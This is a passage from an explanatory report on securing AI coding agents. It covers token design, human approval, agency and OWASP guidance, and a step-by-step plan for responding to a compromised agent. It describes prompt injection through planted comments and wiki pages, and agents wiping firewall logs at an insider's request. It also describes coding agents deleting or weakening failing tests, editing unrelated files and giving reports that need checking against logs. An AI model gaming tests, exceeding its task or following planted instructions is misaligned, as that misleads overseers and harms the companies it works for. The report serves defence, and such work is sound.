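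*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. It argues that each tool call should be checked for what content led to the request as well as whose rights the agent is using. *Bounded Agents* adds that ordinary tokens don't restrict combinations of permitted actions, such as reading private code and then writing to a customer. The secrecy labels that GitHub is developing would address that combination, but a company can't get the same effect just by choosing better scopes.

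Human approval can help if it happens outside the agent's conversation. Hypr, which sells login technology, offers a gateway that sends sensitive requests to a human supervisor, who approves them with a passkey, a login credential held on the supervisor's device. The gateway also keeps the passwords and keys for the company's tools and gives agents only short-lived tokens for particular tools, according to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. This kind of approval would probably have stopped the new administrator account in the ServiceNow case, because knowing someone's e-mail address isn't enough to use their passkey. But the supervisor still has to notice that a request is wrong, and a reply to a customer may look normal.

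### Short-lived tokens and long tasks

A token that expires quickly gives a thief less time to use it and ends a former employee's access sooner. The drawback is that an agent may need to work for longer than the token lasts. Assume, for illustration, that a migration takes 20 hours and each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing and stopping the job. The shorter the token's lifetime, the more renewals the migration needs and the more likely it is to be stopped, though a client that retries would fail less often.

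| Token lifetime | Renewals during the task | Longest that access can continue after the company withdraws it | Chance that a failed renewal stops the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 | 8 hours | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 19 | 1 hour | 1.9% |
| 10 minutes | 119 | 10 minutes | 11.2% |

The third column assumes that the server accepts a token until it expires, without checking whether the company has cancelled it. Reducing a token's lifetime from eight hours to one greatly shortens the time a cancelled token still works and adds little risk of interruption. Reducing it further to ten minutes saves less time and makes failures much more likely, so an hour seems a reasonable starting point for most work.

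To renew an access token without another sign-in, the client often uses a refresh token, a second credential that lasts longer. In an older edition of its documentation, GitHub describes user access tokens that expire after eight hours and refresh tokens that last six months. A thief who steals both can use the refresh token to renew access after the access token expires. Short lifetimes still help when only the access token leaks, for example into a recorded session like those stolen from Cursor. For programs that can't keep a permanent secret, such as desktop applications, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorization server to replace refresh tokens regularly.

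Renewing access through the identity provider also lets the provider check the company's policy each time. If an employee leaves the company at five o'clock, an agent working overnight on their behalf loses access at the next renewal. Agents working for current employees keep their access without anyone having to approve the renewals overnight.

A request for additional rights is different because it may need a person's consent. An agent that needs access to a second repository at three in the morning may have to wait until someone starts work. Granting every right it might need in advance would avoid the delay but restore the broad access that the task limit removed. A company can make waiting less disruptive by having the agent save its progress and pause only where the data is consistent. For most jobs, a delay of a few hours does less harm than an agent can do with a token as broad as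 PocketOS's.

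## What OWASP and government agencies ask of organisations

Since December 2025, several government agencies and OWASP, the nonprofit behind the pipeline advice mentioned earlier, have published guidance on deploying agents, though none of it is law. They agree on most practical steps, such as keeping a list of agents, restricting their access and being able to stop them quickly, but disagree more about how much autonomy an agent should have.

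### The documents and their status

The guidance with the widest official backing is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency in the US and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Two weeks later, the UK's NCSC summarised it for British readers in a blog post, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026).

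Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

More than 100 contributors helped produce OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks for agents, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a web page from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists goal hijacking, supply-chain weaknesses and poisoned memory among the risks. The GitHub comments fit the description of goal hijacking, and the altered Claude Code extension fits that of a supply-chain weakness. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* is a more practical guide for programmers.

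The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the work, which covers agents' identity, security and ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). CAISI also asked outsiders for their views on how to secure agents. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the initiative may lead to guidance that influences what buyers demand from vendors.

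| Document | Date | Status | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's ten risks | 10 December 2025 | Advice from a nonprofit | Builders, defenders and decision-makers |
| NIST's initiative | 17 February 2026 | A programme to develop standards | Industry and other contributors |
| Joint guidance by six agencies | 1 May 2026 | Government advice | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |
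| NCSC blog post | 15 May 2026 | Summary of the joint guidance | Anyone who designs, builds or runs agents |
| NCSC interim advice | 20 August 2026 | Temporary government advice | Organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy |
| OWASP's coding cheat sheet | No date, but refers to tools of 2026 | Advice from a nonprofit | Developers and teams that use coding agents |

### Knowing which agents exist

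The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for a register in which every agent has its own identity and set of permitted roles. A company should regularly compare the register with the agents that are actually running, and its systems should reject any agent or key that isn't listed.

The NCSC's May post, in the text carried by New Business, adds the people involved. A company should decide who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, all before connecting it to real data. An entry for the agent in the sign-in example might look like this:

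| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the customer-portal team |
| Who can stop it | The owner, or whoever is on call for security |
| What it reads | One repository, its tickets and the internal wiki |
| What it can change | Branches in that repository, ticket replies, wiki pages |
| Credentials | Three delegated tokens, each lasting one hour |
| What it can start | Test jobs in the build pipeline |

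The last two rows are easy to leave out, but they matter most in an emergency. A register is also less complete than it looks if developers run agents under their own logins, because those agents have no identity of their own and a comparison based on identities won't find them.

### Limits on access and autonomy

All the agencies recommend least privilege, with temporary credentials where possible. The joint guidance also recommends that systems check an agent's permissions at every request, not just when it starts. It describes a support agent that keeps using old permissions after an attacker has taken over one of its components, which lets it reach account functions that should have required a new check.

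OWASP adds a principle called "least agency", which Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Two agents may have the same permissions for a repository, but one waits for a developer's request while the other starts work by itself at night. Under least agency, an organisation would need a reason to let the second agent start by itself, even though least privilege, which limits access, does not distinguish between the two.

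Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advised in August that agents should always run in a sandbox. Claude Code's default of leaving the sandbox off does not meet this standard. The guidance also ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection and a locally hosted model. OWASP similarly advises running coding agents in containers, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces. It also advises keeping production credentials out of development environments, which would have prevented the weekend disruption at PocketOS.

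### Approval and records

Under the joint guidance, the people who design or run a system, rather than the agent, decide which actions need human approval. These should include actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, deleting critical records or sending data out over the network. Resets and deletions of critical records are rare enough for someone to consider each one properly. But a coding agent contacts the network every time it installs a package, so having to approve every connection would soon cause the fatigue described earlier. The NCSC's August version seems more workable because it uses a list of approved connections and suggests manual approval for those outside agreed limits.

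Records are useful only if the agent can't change them. In one of the joint guidance's examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, and it does. The agencies therefore recommend storing logs where agents can't write to them and having a person review any request to delete them. The NCSC also recommends keeping the agent's transcripts together with network and access records from its sandbox. This produces a lot of material, and according to the joint guidance, much of it may be repetitive and hard to interpret.

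OWASP warns that a coding agent may make a failing test pass by deleting it or weakening what it checks. In the sign-in example, three passing tests would prove little if the agent had rewritten them. An agent may also change files unrelated to the request, and a reviewer who concentrates on the request will miss them. OWASP calls this oversight the most common failure in reviewing agents' code. It recommends making a named developer responsible for each change and using automatic checks to flag deleted tests.

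### Whether to filter prompt injection or contain it

David C of the NCSC advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct control of every tool the model can call. If a company can't tolerate the risk that remains after adding protections, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. David C also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. He gives the same warning about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

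The joint guidance, which the NCSC co-wrote, recommends filters for planted instructions, but it describes input controls as only partial protection and recommends other controls alongside them. OWASP suggests cleaning the text of pull requests before an agent reads it and restricting what the agent can do afterwards. This advice is consistent with David C's, but the long lists of recommendations give little indication of what to do first, so a company with a limited budget could buy a filter and postpone work on permissions. Goel's results support David C's order of firm limits first and filters second.

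### How much autonomy the agencies accept

The joint guidance says organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out most commercial use of coding agents, including the sign-in task, because the company's source code is confidential. But the guidance also explains how to approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took them. Its conclusion recommends beginning with low-risk tasks, so the restriction may be a starting point rather than a permanent limit.

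In its August advice, the NCSC accepts that some companies give agents access to production systems with little or no human involvement. It distinguishes between arrangements where people approve actions beforehand, watch and intervene, or don't review actions at all. For higher-risk work, it recommends keeping human oversight and adding technical limits. Watching is a weaker control than it sounds because agents can act faster than people can review, as the NCSC warned in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

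The August advice is more useful to companies that already use coding agents, because it covers systems they run. Its weakness is that each company sets its own tolerance for risk, and a company in a hurry may set it high. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asked for explicit limits on what agents may plan and do on their own, which at least makes a company write down its choice.

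In September, the NCSC advised security teams that want to automate their own work to rate the risk of each action and automate the lowest-risk ones first. These often advise a person without touching a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, acknowledged that proving an action is low-risk needs more research. Meta's incident supports that caution because it began with an agent's bad advice.

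### Responding to a suspected compromise

Suppose the sign-in agent reads a customer's ticket at 13:40, and at 14:00 an alert shows that its sandbox has refused five connections to an unknown server. David C recommends watching for failed calls like these, because attackers usually need several attempts. The agent may only have been looking for a missing package, but the company treats it as compromised because stopping it for an afternoon would cause little disruption.

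1. The person on call stops the agent by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. The NCSC advises being able to do both, since ending the agent's own process may not be enough. The test jobs it started also have to stop. It is better to pause the agent's machine than to delete it, because the files on it may be evidence.

2. The security team revokes the agent's credentials, using an administrator's account that the agent never had access to. The three tokens in the register are only the beginning. The NCSC counts every key, login grant and open session available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", so the team replaces those too. It then tries the old credentials to confirm that they fail, which Cline didn't do successfully. If a server doesn't check for cancelled tokens, one issued at 13:55 could work until 14:55 unless the team also blocks the agent at that server.

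3. The team copies the session transcript and the network logs to a place where nobody can alter them. OWASP's recommended audit trail adds the model version and the name of the developer who approved each change. Few people should have access to these copies, because transcripts can contain passwords, as Cursor's did. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute. The joint guidance recommends checking agents' reports against independent system logs.

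4. Investigators search every connected system for the agent's identity from 13:40 onwards. This is much easier if the agent had its own identity than if it used a developer's login. The search will miss the pipeline jobs, which run under their own tokens, so investigators have to trace those from the agent's pull request. Following OWASP's advice on reviews, they read every file it changed, including the tests and build settings.

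5. They look for anything the agent wrote that another agent may read. Suppose it edited a wiki page at 13:50, and the company's internal assistant uses that wiki. OWASP advises treating one agent's output as untrusted when another receives it, and warns that a changed rules file can influence every later session. The team restores the earlier versions of the page and of any changed rules file. If the assistant read the page after 13:50, the team pauses it as well and repeats the search for everything it did since.

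6. The owner restarts the agent from a version known to be good, with less access than before. The joint guidance suggests reducing autonomy after a failure and expanding it again only as evaluations justify it. The NCSC suggests keeping early experiments to office hours, when people are available to intervene.

A conventional response plan is most likely to lack the fifth step. Replacing keys and cleaning a laptop does not remove an instruction left on a wiki page, which may look harmless to human readers but which another agent may follow.

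The agencies also want companies to test their response plans. A company could shut down a working agent during normal operations and time how long its last access token keeps working. This would show whether the register is complete and whether the person named in it knows what to do.

### What is binding

None of the documents in the table creates a legal duty. The joint guidance says it is general material that shouldn't be regarded as legal advice, and it tells readers to seek professional advice where it matters. It also recommends that companies define legal accountability for their agents in their own policies. A customer or regulator could still make parts of these documents binding, for instance by writing them into a contract.

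The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has published a report that discusses possible data-protection problems with agentic AI, but it states that the report is neither guidance nor a formal expectation. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, expects the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include protections on AI, particularly on reporting incidents. His expectation gives companies a reason to prepare, but it does not require them to report incidents. The government had carried the bill over to a new session of Parliament in May, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

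### Evidence for the advice

The joint guidance gives no figures on how many organisations follow its recommendations, or on whether those that do have fewer incidents. It also warns that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". In the security vendor Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 32% of organisations reported a prompt injection attack, but that figure alone doesn't show whether good controls would have prevented any harm. IBM's survey of breached companies had a similar limitation.

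Some individual measures have better evidence. Goel's experiment and the GitHub attacks both support removing secrets. Human approval has weaker support, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. People might do better, though, with the few high-stakes actions the agencies have in mind. A company that can't adopt everything at once should therefore start by cutting its agents' access.
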